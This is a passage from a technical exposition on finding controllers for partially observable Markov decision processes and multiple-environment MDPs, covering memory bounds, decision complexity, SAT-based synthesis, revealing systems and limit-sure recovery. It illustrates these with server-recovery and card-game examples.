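In a fully observed MDP, a memoryless policy is enough for each goal in the table below. Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger worked out what each goal requires when states are hidden.

| Goal | With positive probability | With probability 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the safe region | one memory state if the policy may randomise, otherwise linear | exponential |
| Stay in the safe region throughout | exponential | exponential |
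| Return again and again (Büchi) | no bound | exponential |
| Reach and stay (coBüchi) | exponential | no bound |

The lower bound for staying safe comes from another version of the prime loops. At each step, the system jumps back to a visible starting state with probability 1/2, and otherwise moves one step around its loop. Each loop forbids one particular action in its last state. The controller can avoid the forbidden actions by counting, until it reaches a step at which every loop may be in its last state. At that step only a special action is safe, and this action is fatal at any other time. With the four loops above, this happens at step 210, which the system reaches without jumping back with probability about 10⁻⁶³. A controller with fewer than 210 memory states still eventually fails with probability 1, because the system keeps restarting for ever. The event is too unlikely to justify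 the extra memory in practice, but a guarantee for an endless run has to cover it.

"No bound" means that some systems require infinite memory. *Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that could describe a standby server. The standby copies the main server's data, and the agent has to keep switching over for ever. At each step the copy is completed with probability 1/2, but the agent can't see when. If the agent switches over after the copy is complete, the switch succeeds and a new copy begins. If it switches too early, the data are permanently lost.

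An agent with unlimited memory can wait for n steps before the n-th switch, which then fails with probability 1/2ⁿ. All the switches succeed with probability

(1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/8) ⋯ ≈ 0.289.

If a bounded-memory controller keeps switching, its risk of losing the data at each switch stays above some fixed positive level, so it eventually loses the data with probability 1.

Belly and colleagues give a similar example, except that an early switch does no lasting harm. The agent must succeed infinitely often and fail only finitely often. The schedule of ever longer waits achieves this with probability 1, with an average of one failure over the whole infinite run. Again, no bounded-memory controller can do this.

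For both entries marked "no bound", no algorithm can decide in every case whether a suitable policy exists. But Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol prove that if any bounded-memory controller achieves one of these two goals, then so does one with at most 2⁶ⁿ memory states, where n is the number of system states. They show that any successful controller still succeeds after its memory states are merged according to a fixed scheme. This bound lets an algorithm decide in exponential time whether a suitable bounded-memory controller exists.

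For 20 states the bound is about 10³⁶, which is too large to be of much use as a design target. These controllers may also have to remember more than the belief support. The paper gives a system in which some bounded-memory controller reaches the safe region and stays there with probability 1, but no controller that remembers only the belief support can do this.

### How hard it is to find a controller

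Deciding whether almost-sure recovery is possible in a POMDP is EXPTIME-complete. This means an exponential-time algorithm exists for the problem, and every problem solvable in exponential time reduces to it in polynomial time.

To prove the hardness, Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger start from a known translation of exponential-time computations into games where the controller sees only part of the state and an opponent determines what happens next. The proof then replaces the opponent with uniformly random choices. If the controller can win against every opponent, it also wins against random choices. If some opponent can beat it, that opponent needs at most 2ⁿ moves in a game with n states, and random choices reproduce those moves with positive probability. So the controller recovers with probability 1 exactly when it can win the original game.

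The problem becomes easier when the designer fixes the number of memory states in advance. Chatterjee, Chmelík and Davies (2015), in *A Symbolic SAT-based Algorithm for Almost-sure Reachability with Small Strategies in POMDPs*, prove that it is then NP-complete. If a suitable controller exists, its description is short, and a graph search can check it quickly. The description only has to list which actions and memory updates have positive probability, because their exact probabilities don't affect the answer. Fixing the memory helps less when the designer asks for a threshold such as 0.999 instead of probability 1. According to Asadi and colleagues' work on small-memory policies, that question is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution.

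The general recovery problem is EXPTIME-hard, so it unconditionally has no polynomial-time algorithm. This follows because some exponential-time problems provably have none. In the worst case, the running time of any algorithm for the recovery problem grows at least as fast as 2^(n^c), where n is the input size and c is some positive constant.

NP-hardness rules out a polynomial-time algorithm only if P ≠ NP, which nobody has proved. Researchers used to draw a stronger conclusion by assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. In October 2026 an AI system from OpenAI refuted the hypothesis with a machine-checked proof, which Lance Fortnow discusses in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Researchers can therefore no longer use the hypothesis to conclude from NP-hardness that the search for a small controller takes exponential time.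 The refutation doesn't immediately give a fast search either, because the new bound depends on the number of variables in a formula, and the formulas that describe controllers have many more variables than the system has states.

### Searching with a SAT solver

A SAT solver is a program that looks for values of true-or-false variables that make a logical formula true. Chatterjee, Chmelík and Davies translate the search for a controller with μ memory states into such a formula. Its variables record four kinds of fact:

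- whether the controller may take action a in memory state m;
- whether it may move from m to m′ after a given observation and action;
- whether the system and the controller can get into the pair (s, m);
- whether a path of at most j steps leads from (s, m) to the safe region.

The formula requires that the starting pair is reachable, that every pair that can follow a reachable pair is reachable too, and that every reachable pair has a path of at most k steps to the safe region. If the solver finds suitable values, they describe a working controller. If it proves that none exist, and k is at least μ times the number of system states, then no controller of that size works. The designer can start with small values of k and μ and increase them.

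The paper compares this method with an algorithm that constructs the belief supports explicitly. In the Hallway problems, a robot that sees only the walls next to it has to reach a goal without entering a trap. In Escape, a robot has to avoid a moving pursuer that it sees only at close range. In RockSample, a rover has to collect good rocks, and collecting a bad one destroys it. The times in the table don't include the time spent constructing the formula.

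| Problem | System states | Memory states | SAT solver | Explicit belief supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway | 3,573 | 2 | 0.6 s | 129 s |
| Hallway | 39,273 | 2 | 1,157 s | none within 30 minutes |
| Escape | 6,564 | 5 | 60 s | 689 s |
| Escape | 20,739 | 5 | 505 s | none within 30 minutes |
| RockSample | 25,173 | 2 | 79 s | 197 s |

The solver also proved that no controller without memory works for the Hallway robots and that no controller with four memory states works for the Escape robots. These are grid worlds made for testing, so they don't show how much memory a real server would require. Still, systems with tens of thousands of states can have working controllers with two or five memory states, even though the memory required is exponential in the worst case.

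The designer still has to guess μ and k. Junges and colleagues avoid this by building the controller in pieces. Their algorithm searches for a simple policy that works from some belief supports. It then adds an action to the model that means "follow that policy from here", and searches again. Later policies can use these shortcuts, so the combined controller may need far more memory than any single piece. The formula requires a path to the goal from each individual state, so the mistaken equivalence described earlier doesn't affect the controllers the algorithm finds.

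On one problem with 816 states and about 8 × 10²⁵ belief supports, this algorithm found a controller in 226 seconds, while the single-formula method found none within 15 minutes. On another, with 65 states and 3 × 10¹⁷ belief supports, it took less than a second, while the single-formula method took 195 seconds with the best settings the experimenters could find. The number of belief supports is evidently a poor guide to how hard a particular case is. The algorithm may stop without finding a controller even though one exists, but it missed nothing in the tests where Junges and colleagues could compare it with an exhaustive method.

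### Showing the true state from time to time

The designer can also change the system so that the controller sometimes learns the true state. Belly and colleagues call a POMDP strongly revealing if every transition has a positive probability of producing a signal that identifies the new state with certainty. An engineer could arrange this with a full diagnostic that runs at random, say after one action in a hundred, and reports the exact state.

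In the prime-loop system, such a diagnostic makes memory unnecessary. The controller waits until a report shows that the system is in the last state of its loop, then commits. It succeeds with probability 1, after 425 steps on average if each state has a 1% chance of being reported. A controller that can also remember the last report and count steps from there needs at most 18 memory states and takes a little over 100 steps. In the standby server example, the agent switches over only when a report confirms that the copy is complete, so it never loses the data and no longer needs infinite memory.

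Some systems gain less, but the worst entries in the memory table no longer apply. In a strongly revealing POMDP, a controller with exponential memory suffices to reach the safe region and stay there with probability 1, and the same holds for every parity objective. An exponential-time algorithm can decide whether such a controller exists. It can treat each belief support as a single state because a revelation will eventually distinguish between the states in the set. Even with these revelations, the problem remains EXPTIME-complete for reaching and staying.

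Asadi and colleagues extended these results in December 2025. They proved that every strongly revealing POMDP with a parity objective has a policy that attains the best possible probability of success, so almost-sure and limit-sure success coincide. They also showed how to approximate that probability in exponential time, which no algorithm can do for POMDPs in general.

Their proof includes an explicit bound for a controller that has to reach a target and know that it has done so. Let n be the number of states, a the number of actions and δ the smallest non-zero transition probability. If the controller picks at random among the actions that don't lower its chances, then within n + 2 steps it knows with probability at least

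δ² (δ/a)ⁿ

that it has reached the target or can no longer do so. With 20 states, two actions and δ = 0.01, this is about 10⁻⁵⁰. The bound is enough to prove that the controller will find out eventually, but it says almost nothing about how long a real system would take.

The reports that reveal the state have to be infallible. Belly and colleagues illustrate this with a version of the tiger problem, in which an agent must open one of two doors and a tiger waits behind the other. Each time the agent listens, it gets a correct hint with probability 0.80, a misleading hint with probability 0.15 and definite proof with probability 0.05. Hints never remove either door from the belief support, so the agent could never choose with certainty from hints alone. If it waits for proof, which takes 20 listens on average, it can choose the right door with probability 1. Similarly, a diagnostic that is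 right 99.9% of the time gives strong evidence but doesn't make a system revealing.

The reports also have to cover every transition, including those into failed states. A monitoring service that goes down with the server it monitors breaks the condition just when the agent needs its reports. Given the model, a program can quickly test the condition by checking each transition.

A weaker condition requires that, whatever the controller does, it learns the exact state infinitely often with probability 1. A system that keeps restarting satisfies this condition if the controller can see the restarts. Under this condition, an algorithm can decide whether the controller can return to a safe state again and again, or reach the safe states and stay there, with probability 1. The problem remains undecidable for some combinations of these goals, such as succeeding infinitely often while failing only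 finitely often. The algorithm that checks whether a system meets the condition takes exponential time.

Occasional reports of the state can't guarantee success when the controller has to act before the next report arrives. In another of Belly and colleagues' examples, the system moves at random into one of two states that look the same but require different actions at the next step. A controller that can see the full state always succeeds. If the reports come only some of the time, the controller sometimes has to guess, and no policy succeeds with probability 1. An engineer who relies on random diagnostics therefore also has to give the agent a harmless way to wait for the next one.

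## Recovery with probability close to one

An agent that can wait harmlessly but cannot tell when it has waited long enough may be unable to recover with probability 1, yet able to recover with probability as close to 1 as its operator likes. In the previous section's standby example, the agent had to switch over repeatedly without seeing whether the copy was complete. Suppose now that it has to commit to the standby only once. Each wait still completes an unfinished copy with probability 1/2, and committing too early loses the data permanently. Asadi and colleagues use a system of this shape in their work on small-memory policies to show that limit-sure recovery differs from almost-sure recovery.

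An agent that waits k times and then commits fails only if the copy is still unfinished, which has probability 2⁻ᵏ. It needs k + 1 memory states to count the waits. A memoryless agent can instead commit with a small probability e at each step. While the copy is unfinished, each step ends in a premature commitment with probability e, completes the copy with probability (1 − e)/2, and otherwise changes nothing. Once the copy is complete, further waiting does no harm. The agent therefore succeeds with probability

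((1 − e)/2) / (e + (1 − e)/2) = (1 − e)/(1 + e).

It commits after 1/e steps on average. With e = 0.01, it succeeds with probability about 0.980 and takes 100 steps.

| Controller | Memory states | Probability of failure | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit with probability 0.01 at each step | 1 | 0.020 | 100 |
| Commit with probability 0.001 at each step | 1 | 0.0020 | 1,000 |
| Wait 10 times, then commit | 11 | 0.00098 | 11 |
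| Wait 10 times, then commit with probability 0.01 at each step | 11 | 0.000019 | 110 |
| Wait 20 times, then commit | 21 | 0.00000095 | 21 |

The counting agent needs one more memory state and one more step to halve its error, while the memoryless agent needs about twice as much time. The memoryless agent would have to wait about 2.1 million steps on average to match the last row.

### Why no single controller is enough

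No policy recovers this server with probability 1. A policy must commit to recover, but if it commits after t waits, the copy is still unfinished with probability 2⁻ᵗ. Tracking the belief support does not help, because the support contains both "finished" and "unfinished" after any number of waits.

As e shrinks, the memoryless policies approach the policy that waits forever. Their success probabilities approach 1, but waiting forever succeeds with probability 0, because the only action that can complete the recovery is the one whose probability goes to 0 in the limit. On the fully observed server with two repairs, by contrast, the limit policy always retries, and retrying fixes the server.

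Limit-sure recovery is therefore a property of a system and an infinite family of controllers, but a supplier can deliver only one of them. A certificate can cover only that controller, at one stated error level. For example, one could certify that the controller with e = 0.01 recovers the server with probability at least 0.98. This is easy to check given the model, because solving a system of linear equations gives the probability of success in the controller's Markov chain.

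The certificate is only as reliable as the probabilities in the model. If each wait completes the copy with probability 0.1 instead of 0.5, an agent that commits after ten waits fails about 35% of the time instead of 0.1%. The certificate also covers only a single recovery. If the main server fails 50 times independently, the controller with e = 0.01 has only about a 37% chance of recovering from all of the failures.

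### Why no algorithm can answer the limit-sure question

It is easy to see that the standby server allows limit-sure recovery, but no algorithm can decide for every POMDP whether such recovery is possible. *Undecidability Results for Probabilistic Automata* (Fijalkow, 2017) gives a short proof, based on a construction that Gimbert and Oualhadj published in 2010. The controller in the proof observes nothing, so a deterministic policy is a fixed sequence of actions.

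The proof starts from a small system with two actions, "check" and "simulate". From the start, a check moves the system to the left or the right with probability 1/2 each. Another check wins if the system is on the left and loses if it is on the right. Between the two checks the controller can simulate as often as it likes. Each simulation leaves a system on the left where it is with probability x, and a system on the right with probability 1 − x. Otherwise the system goes back to the start. After n simulations, the odds of left against right are therefore

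(x / (1 − x))ⁿ to 1.

If x is above 1/2, these odds grow without limit as n grows. The system has usually returned to the start by then, and the next check then just begins another round. With x = 0.6 and n = 20, the odds are about 3,325 to 1, and the controller needs about 55,000 rounds on average, or 1.1 million steps, before one is decisive. If x is 1/2 or less, simulating never favours the left, and no policy wins with probability above 1/2.

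Fijalkow then replaces the simulation with a second hidden system. The controller chooses a sequence of inputs, which the system accepts with a probability that depends on the sequence. This probability serves as x. Limit-sure success is now possible exactly when the system accepts some sequence with probability above 1/2.

No algorithm can decide whether such a sequence exists, because hidden systems can do arithmetic with probabilities. A system with a few states can read a string of binary digits a₁a₂…aₙ and accept it with probability 0.a₁a₂…aₙ, written in binary. Another system can compare two strings by tossing a fair coin. On heads, it accepts with the probability encoded by the first string, and on tails, with one minus the probability encoded by the second. Its overall probability of accepting is exactly 1/2 only if the two encoded probabilities are equal. This comparison can encode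 Post's Correspondence Problem, a standard undecidable problem. Given a list of pairs of strings, the problem is to decide whether some selection of pairs, with repeats allowed, spells the same text when the first strings are joined as when the second strings are. A further construction turns the test for exactly 1/2 into a test for exceeding a threshold.

In every system that the proof builds, the probability of success either can be made arbitrarily close to 1 or is always at most 1/2. No algorithm can distinguish these two cases in general, so no algorithm can reliably give even a rough estimate of how high the probability can go.

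Unlike almost-sure recovery, limit-sure recovery can depend on the exact probabilities. In the left-right system, x = 0.5 and x = 0.501 give the same support, but the best achievable probability of winning is 1/2 when x = 0.5 and arbitrarily close to 1 when x = 0.501. An estimate of x whose margin of error includes 1/2 therefore can't settle whether limit-sure recovery is possible. Asking only about the support doesn't make the problem easier. *Two Recursively Inseparable Problems for Probabilistic Automata* (Fijalkow, Gimbert and colleagues, 2017) shows that no algorithm can separate the systems in which limit-sure success is possible whatever the probabilities from those in which it is impossible whatever the probabilities. The paper's motivating example is a chip with known wiring but unknown failure rates, which an engineer wants to bring to a particular initial state.

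*Deciding the Value 1 Problem of Probabilistic Leaktight Automata* (Fijalkow, Gimbert and Oualhadj, 2011) proves that the question is also undecidable for systems with a single random transition. It does give an algorithm for one class, the leaktight automata. *What is known about the Value 1 Problem for Probabilistic Automata?* (Fijalkow, 2014) reports that this class contains every other class then known to be decidable. If the goal is instead to stay in the safe region throughout, *The Decidability Frontier for Probabilistic Automata on Infinite Words* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Tracol, 2011) shows that the limit-sure question is decidable for a controller that sees nothing.

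### Fixing the number of memory states

For any fixed error tolerance ε, bounded memory is enough in every POMDP, as Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs*. If a policy recovers with probability at least 1 − ε/2, then for some k it recovers within k steps with probability at least 1 − ε. A bounded-memory controller can copy those k steps.

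The question therefore remains undecidable when restricted to bounded-memory controllers of any size, as Asadi and colleagues note in their paper on revealing POMDPs. No algorithm can compute, from the model and ε, how many memory states are enough. If one could, we could approximate the best result for controllers of that size and so distinguish the two extremes in Fijalkow's proof.

Asadi and colleagues prove, in the paper with the wait-or-commit example, that the limit-sure question is NP-complete once the designer fixes the number of memory states. They first guess the memory-update function and treat each pair of a system state and a memory state as a single state, which leaves only memoryless policies to consider. Each action then becomes an instruction of the form "do a if the observation is z, and otherwise do nothing", so a policy is a single list of probabilities, one for each instruction.

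Almost-sure recovery depends only on which actions the policy uses, while limit-sure recovery also depends on how rare those actions are relative to each other. A rank policy sets this rarity by giving each action it uses a whole-number rank i and choosing the action with probability proportional to εⁱ. On the standby server, waiting has rank 0 and committing has rank 1, which gives a success probability of 1/(1 + 2ε).

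Some systems need more than two ranks. Suppose that an agent has to drain the traffic from a server, copy its data and switch over, in that order. Doing a task too early is fatal, repeating a finished task is harmless, and the agent has neither memory nor feedback. If copying and switching both have rank 1, the agent is as likely to switch as to copy once the traffic has gone, so it fails about half the time. With ranks 0, 1 and 2, it succeeds with probability

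1 / ((1 + ε + ε²)(1 + ε)),

which tends to 1 as ε shrinks. At ε = 0.01 this is 0.980, and the agent takes about 10,000 steps on average. A controller with three memory states would do the job in three steps and never fail.

### Checking a rank policy

To evaluate a rank policy, the checker has to work out where the system goes as ε approaches zero. It can't set ε to zero, because the agent would then wait or drain forever. Suppose, for example, that a finished copy on the standby server goes stale again with probability 0.1 at each wait. When ε is small, the system moves back and forth between "finished" and "unfinished" many times before the agent commits. These two states form a communicating class, which is a set of states where the probability that the system visits every state in the set before leaving it tends to 1 as ε approaches zero.

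An exit graph shows one way of leaving such a class. It contains a transition from each state in the class, chosen so that following the transitions always leads out. Its weight is the sum of the ranks of the actions behind those transitions. Two exit graphs have the lowest weight here, which is 1:

- An unfinished copy is completed during a wait (rank 0), and the agent commits to a finished copy (rank 1).
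- A finished copy goes stale during a wait (rank 0), and the agent commits to an unfinished copy (rank 1).

As ε shrinks, the effect of heavier exit graphs on the exit probabilities becomes negligible. The probabilities of the remaining exits are proportional to the products of the transition probabilities in their graphs, so the odds of success against failure are 0.5 to 0.1, and the probability that the agent recovers the server approaches 5/6. Counting its waits wouldn't help the agent, because the copy is usable with probability below 5/6 after any number of them.

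The checking algorithm starts with each state as a separate class and finds the exits that belong to lowest-weight graphs. It then merges any classes whose exits lead only to one another, and repeats the process. Any two classes are disjoint or nested, so a system with n states has at most 2n − 1 of them. Finding a lowest-weight exit graph is a minimum spanning tree problem, so the whole check takes polynomial time. The policy passes if every class reachable from the start, other than the safe region, has an exit.

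A rank policy exists whenever some family of memoryless policies achieves limit-sure recovery. The proof uses a theorem of logic to write the family's action probabilities as power series in ε, possibly with fractional exponents. Only the smallest exponent for each action affects which exits survive. The conditions on these smallest exponents are linear inequalities, and if the inequalities have a solution, they have one in whole numbers with polynomially many digits. The memory-update function and the list of ranks are therefore a short witness, so the problem is in NP.

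The paper shows that the problem is NP-hard by encoding 3-SAT, which asks whether some assignment of truth values satisfies every clause of a formula. The system picks a clause at random and goes through its three literals, showing the controller only the name of each variable. The controller answers "true" or "false". It wins as soon as an answer makes a literal true, and loses if none does. A memoryless controller must treat a variable the same way in every clause, so if the formula is unsatisfiable and has m clauses, the controller loses with probability at least 1/m. It can therefore win with probability arbitrarily close to 1 only if the formula is satisfiable.

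The result also holds for any memory limit polynomial in the size of the system, and when the goal is to return to safe states again and again or to reach them and stay there. The paper leaves implementation, perhaps with a SAT solver, to future work.

The check uses the ranks and the support of the model, but no exact probabilities. So with fixed memory, errors in the probabilities again don't change the answer. But in the left-right system, x = 0.6 and x = 0.4 give the same support, and with x = 0.4 no policy wins more than half the time. The answer for x = 0.6 must therefore be "no" for every fixed number of memory states, even though a controller with 21 memory states wins with probability 0.9997. That "no" isn't a good reason to reject a controller if the operator would be content with 0.999.

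### When uncertainty cannot spread

An estimate of the best achievable probability would be more useful to that operator. For POMDPs in general, no algorithm can approximate this probability even to within 1/3. The main result of Fijalkow and colleagues' 2026 paper is an algorithm that approximates it to any desired precision for a class they call posterior-deterministic POMDPs.

A POMDP is posterior-deterministic if the current state, the action and the resulting observation together determine the next state. In symbols, for every state q, action a and observation o, at most one state q′ satisfies

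T(o, q′ | q, a) > 0,

where T gives the probability of observing o and moving to q′. An agent that once knows the state will then know it forever, and the number of states in the belief support never grows. Chance can still affect where the system goes, provided that the observation shows the result to anyone who knew the previous state.

The slow server with a leak or a disk fault belongs to this class. A restart may cure a leak, and the readings show whether it did. A restart leaves a disk fault unchanged. The standby server doesn't belong, because the agent can't tell whether a wait has completed the copy. The class also includes systems whose hidden part never changes, such as a multiple-environment MDP with a known probability for each environment.

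The algorithm explores a tree of beliefs, which here are full probability distributions over states, and computes a lower and an upper bound on the best probability of success. Simply exploring further isn't always enough to bring the bounds together, since the agent may be able to go round the same belief supports forever. The paper adds three operations:

- **Split.** Sometimes the agent can stay among certain belief supports while different hidden states produce observations with different frequencies. By staying long enough it can tell those states apart with any desired confidence, so the algorithm treats each distinguishable group separately.
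- **Exit.** If the observations there carry no such information, only finitely many beliefs can arise, and the algorithm tries every way of leaving.
- **Cut.** The algorithm discards any state whose probability falls below ε/(2n), where n is the number of states.

Cuts are necessary in the slow server example because scans that raise no alarm make a disk fault less and less likely but never rule it out. If the two faults are equally likely at first, the model has four states and ε is 0.01, then the cut-off is 0.00125 and the algorithm discards the disk fault after ten scans without an alarm. The cuts add at most ε/2 to the error in total, because the belief support never grows and each cut makes it smaller.

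The paper's bound on the running time is triply exponential in the size of the input, so for now the result is mainly of theoretical interest. An approximation with a tolerance of 0.001 also can't distinguish a best probability of exactly 1 from one of 0.9999, so it doesn't by itself decide the limit-sure question. But it can show that a claimed recovery probability is impossible. If the algorithm returns 0.95 with the same tolerance, no controller of any size recovers the system with probability above 0.951, and a supplier who promises 0.99 is wrong about either the controller or the model.

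## Several possible environments and opponents

An agent may see a server's full state and still not know how the server will respond, because any of several known faults could be causing the problem. A multiple-environment MDP models this with a finite list of MDPs over the same states and actions. The controller doesn't know which MDP it is in, so a single policy has to succeed in all of them. Raskin and Sankur (2018) introduced the model in *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes*, using the example of a treatment guideline that has to work for two groups of patients whom doctors cannot tell apart.

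The hidden part of such a system never changes, so an environment that the observations have ruled out stays ruled out, whereas in a POMDP the belief support can grow again. The model assigns no probabilities to the environments, so an agent may need to randomize. Suppose there are two possible faults, each fixed by a different repair, and the agent can attempt only one repair. An agent that always picks the same repair never fixes the other fault, while one that tosses a coin has a one-half chance of fixing whichever fault is present. In a POMDP, where each fault has a known probability, some deterministic policy does as well as any random one.

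For this reason Chatterjee and colleagues, whose card games illustrated limit-sure recovery earlier, describe the two models as incomparable. *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs* (van der Vegt, Jansen and Junges, 2023) instead treats multiple-environment MDPs as a special kind of POMDP. The disagreement doesn't matter for almost-sure recovery, because the policy must succeed with probability 1 in each environment, however likely that environment is.

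### The missing card

A player who has to name the card missing from a deck faces 52 possible environments, one for each card that could be missing. The player can win with probability 1 by remembering every card seen so far, but this memory has up to 2⁵² states (about 4.5 × 10¹⁵), one for each possible set of seen cards.

Far fewer memory states are enough. The controller can test one candidate for the missing card at a time, waiting for the other 51 cards to appear in a fixed order. If the candidate appears, the controller moves on to the next one and starts a new list. If the whole list appears first, the controller names the candidate. It can't name the wrong card, because a wrong candidate's list includes the missing card and so never ends. With probability 1, it also doesn't get stuck on a wrong candidate, because that card is in the deck and eventually appears. The controller only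 has to remember the candidate and its place in the list, which takes 52 × 51 = 2,652 memory states.

It wastes effort by starting the list again for each suspect. A better controller numbers the cards from 1 to 52 and remembers two numbers, j and k, to record that it has seen all of the first k cards except card j. It then waits for either card j or card k + 1. If card k + 1 appears, k goes up by one. If card j appears, card k + 1 becomes the new suspect and k goes up by one. At most one of the two cards is missing, so the controller always makes progress, and after 51 steps only one suspect is left.

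| What the controller remembers | Memory states | Average number of draws |
|---|---|---|
| Every card it has seen | about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ | 230 |
| A suspect and a place in the list of other cards | 2,652 | 3,902 |
| The numbers j and k | 1,326 | 1,976 |

A controller needs at least 51 memory states to win with probability 1. As in the prime-loop system, the shortest route to a guess never repeats a memory state, so with fewer than 51 states it is too short to include 51 different cards.

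The belief support of this system is the set of environments that are still possible. Remembering this set is always enough for almost-sure recovery, but it can take far more memory than necessary, as in the deck example. There, the player can forget and still recover because reshuffling brings every card back.

van der Vegt and colleagues construct a system in which the evidence doesn't come back. In terms of a server, suppose there are 20 possible faults in ten pairs, and the agent runs one test per pair, once only. The test gives result A if the first fault of the pair is the real one, B if the second is, and A or B at random if the real fault belongs to another pair. Each result therefore rules out exactly one fault. After ten tests, ten faults remain possible, and the agent may attempt exactly ten repairs, each of which fixes one fault. It has to attempt precisely the ten repairs that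 match the remaining faults. There are 2¹⁰ possible sets of remaining faults, so it needs at least 1,024 memory states. In general, 2n environments can require 2ⁿ memory states, even though the system has only about 4n states.

### The duplicated card

When the player has to name a duplicated card instead, the player can never rule out an environment with certainty, because every card can appear in every environment. The environments differ only in how often each card appears, so the player can win only limit-surely.

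To see how much memory this takes, suppose the player already knows that the extra card is either a particular queen or a particular king. Only those two cards carry any information. If the queen is the duplicate, it appears twice as often as the king. A player who keeps a running score of queens minus kings, and guesses as soon as one card leads by b, is wrong with probability

1 / (1 + 2ᵇ).

Tracking the score takes 2b − 1 memory states, where b is the lead at which the player guesses. With five states, the player guesses when the lead reaches three and is wrong one time in nine.

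On the standby server, where the agent had to wait for a copy before it committed, a memoryless controller could reduce its risk as far as desired by being more patient. Here, more patience reduces the risk only up to a point. Hellman and Cover proved this in 1970 for a slightly different task. Their machine has m memory states and reads an endless series of independent observations drawn from one of two known distributions. After each observation it guesses which distribution is the source, and it can change its answer any number of times. Its error is the long-run share of wrong answers, averaged over the two distributions.

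The likelihood ratio of an observation is its probability under one distribution divided by its probability under the other. Let γ be the largest likelihood ratio divided by the smallest. If the two distributions are equally likely at first, no machine has an error below

1 / (1 + γ^((m−1)/2)).

In the card game, the ratio is 2 for the queen, 1/2 for the king and 1 for every other card, so γ = 4. With m = 5, the floor is 1/17, or about 0.059.

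We can check this using the long-run share of time the machine spends in each memory state. If the machine can get from any state to any other, this share is proportional to a sum over trees. Each tree consists of m − 1 transitions that lead from all the other states to that one, and it contributes the product of their probabilities to the sum. Switching the duplicate from the king to the queen changes each transition probability by a factor between 1/2 and 2, so it changes each product by a factor of at most 2⁴ = 16 in either direction. The odds of answering "queen" rather than "king" can therefore change by a factor of at most 16 × 16 = 256. The best machine splits this factor evenly, with odds of 16 to 1 in favour of the right answer in both cases, which gives an error of 1/17.

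A simple counter doesn't come close to this floor. Suppose the five memory states form a row, and the machine moves up for a queen and down for a king. If the queen is the duplicate, the machine divides its time among the states in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4 : 8 : 16 and gives the wrong answer about 16% of the time. *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory (2023)*, a survey, explains how Hellman and Cover improved on this by making the machine leave the two end states only rarely. It then spends almost all its time at the ends, where its answers are most reliable, and splits that time between them 16 to 1. The error approaches 1/17 as leaving becomes rarer, but the machine takes longer and longer to change its answer.

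Unlike this machine, the card player makes one irrevocable guess, which takes no memory because it ends the game. The same argument applies, but every memory state now needs a way out, so there are m transitions to count instead of m − 1. The floor becomes 1 / (1 + γ^(m/2)), or 1/33 for five memory states. The player can approach this floor by guessing with only a small probability when a lead would reach three, and otherwise leaving the score at two.

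| Controller with five memory states | Answer | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Simple counter | can change | 0.161 |
| Counter that rarely leaves its end states | can change | approaches 0.059 |
| Guess as soon as one card leads by three | final | 0.111 |
| Guess only rarely at that point | final | approaches 0.030 |

So no fixed number of memory states gives limit-sure success in this game, even with only two suspects. But each additional memory state roughly halves the lower limit on the error of a final guess, and ten states are enough for an error below one in a thousand.

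The general-purpose method that Chatterjee and colleagues use in their proof is much more expensive. It estimates the frequency of a single event from

N = 2 ln(1/ε) / η²

trials, where η is the smallest non-zero difference between corresponding transition probabilities in two environments. In the card game η = 1/53, so an error of 0.001 takes 38,808 draws. The paper puts the extra memory at about 4N states, or 155,000. That seems too low for the controller in the proof, which keeps one counter for the trials and another for the event. Together the counters can take about 750 million pairs of values. A running score avoids the problem.

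Hellman and Cover's theorem assumes that both distributions are known exactly. *Memory Constrained Adversarial Hypothesis Testing (2026)* extends it to hypotheses that each allow a set of distributions, from which an adversary chooses. It describes a machine with S + 1 states whose worst-case error is no higher than that of the best machine with S states, so the number of states needed to reach a given worst-case error is known to within one.

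### Deciding whether one policy works everywhere

A controller can sometimes recover without finding out which environment it is in. Suppose a server has one of several faults, and each fix works half the time on its own fault and does nothing otherwise. The controller can keep trying the fixes in turn until the server recovers.

Chatterjee and colleagues show that taking turns works more generally. Suppose W is a set of states such that each environment has a policy that recovers almost surely without leaving W. As long as the observations rule out no environment, a controller can follow the first environment's policy for as many steps as there are states in W, then the second environment's policy, and so on. Every round includes the right policy, which has a fixed positive chance of success, and recovery remains possible after the wrong ones because they stay in W. With |Q| states and |E|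 environments, this takes at most |Q| · |E| memory states.

When an observation does rule something out, the controller faces the same problem with a shorter list. It needs one rotation for each possible set of remaining environments, so

|Q| · |E| · 2^|E|

memory states are always enough. The bound also covers the goals of returning again and again and of reaching and staying. Suilen (2024), in *A PSPACE Algorithm for Almost-Sure Rabin Objectives in Multi-Environment MDPs*, likewise concludes that the controller's size is exponential only in the number of environments. A server with thousands of states and three possible faults therefore needs no huge controller.

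The decision algorithm follows the same plan. For each transition that is possible in some environments and impossible in others, it first solves the problem for the environments in which the transition is possible. It then searches for the largest suitable set W. Each recursive call handles fewer environments, so the calls are nested at most |E| deep. The algorithm therefore runs in polynomial space (PSPACE), although it may take exponential time. It can establish that a controller exists without writing the controller down, which could take exponential space.

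Van der Vegt and colleagues prove that the problem is also PSPACE-hard by encoding logical formulas of the form "there is an x₁ such that for all y₁ there is an x₂ such that …". The controller sets the x variables, and coin tosses set the y variables. Each clause of the formula has its own environment, in which the system reaches the target as soon as some literal of that clause is true. Since the controller isn't told which environment it is in, it succeeds with probability 1 only if it can satisfy every clause for every outcome of the coin tosses.

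Limit-sure recovery allows a controller to drop an environment from the list without proof, based on observed frequencies, as in the duplicated card game. The controller can also try something that would almost surely work in one environment, and give up on that environment after enough failures. For example, an agent that doesn't know whether a server has a memory leak or a disk fault might restart the server many times and then rebuild the disk. The agent has to give up on environments in a suitable order, because the attempts made for one must not spoil its chances in the others. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that an algorithm can work this out, again in polynomial space.

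| Question | State visible, one environment | Fixed number of environments | Any number of environments | POMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach with probability 1 | polynomial time | polynomial time | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| Reach and stay with probability 1 | polynomial time | polynomial time | PSPACE-complete | undecidable |
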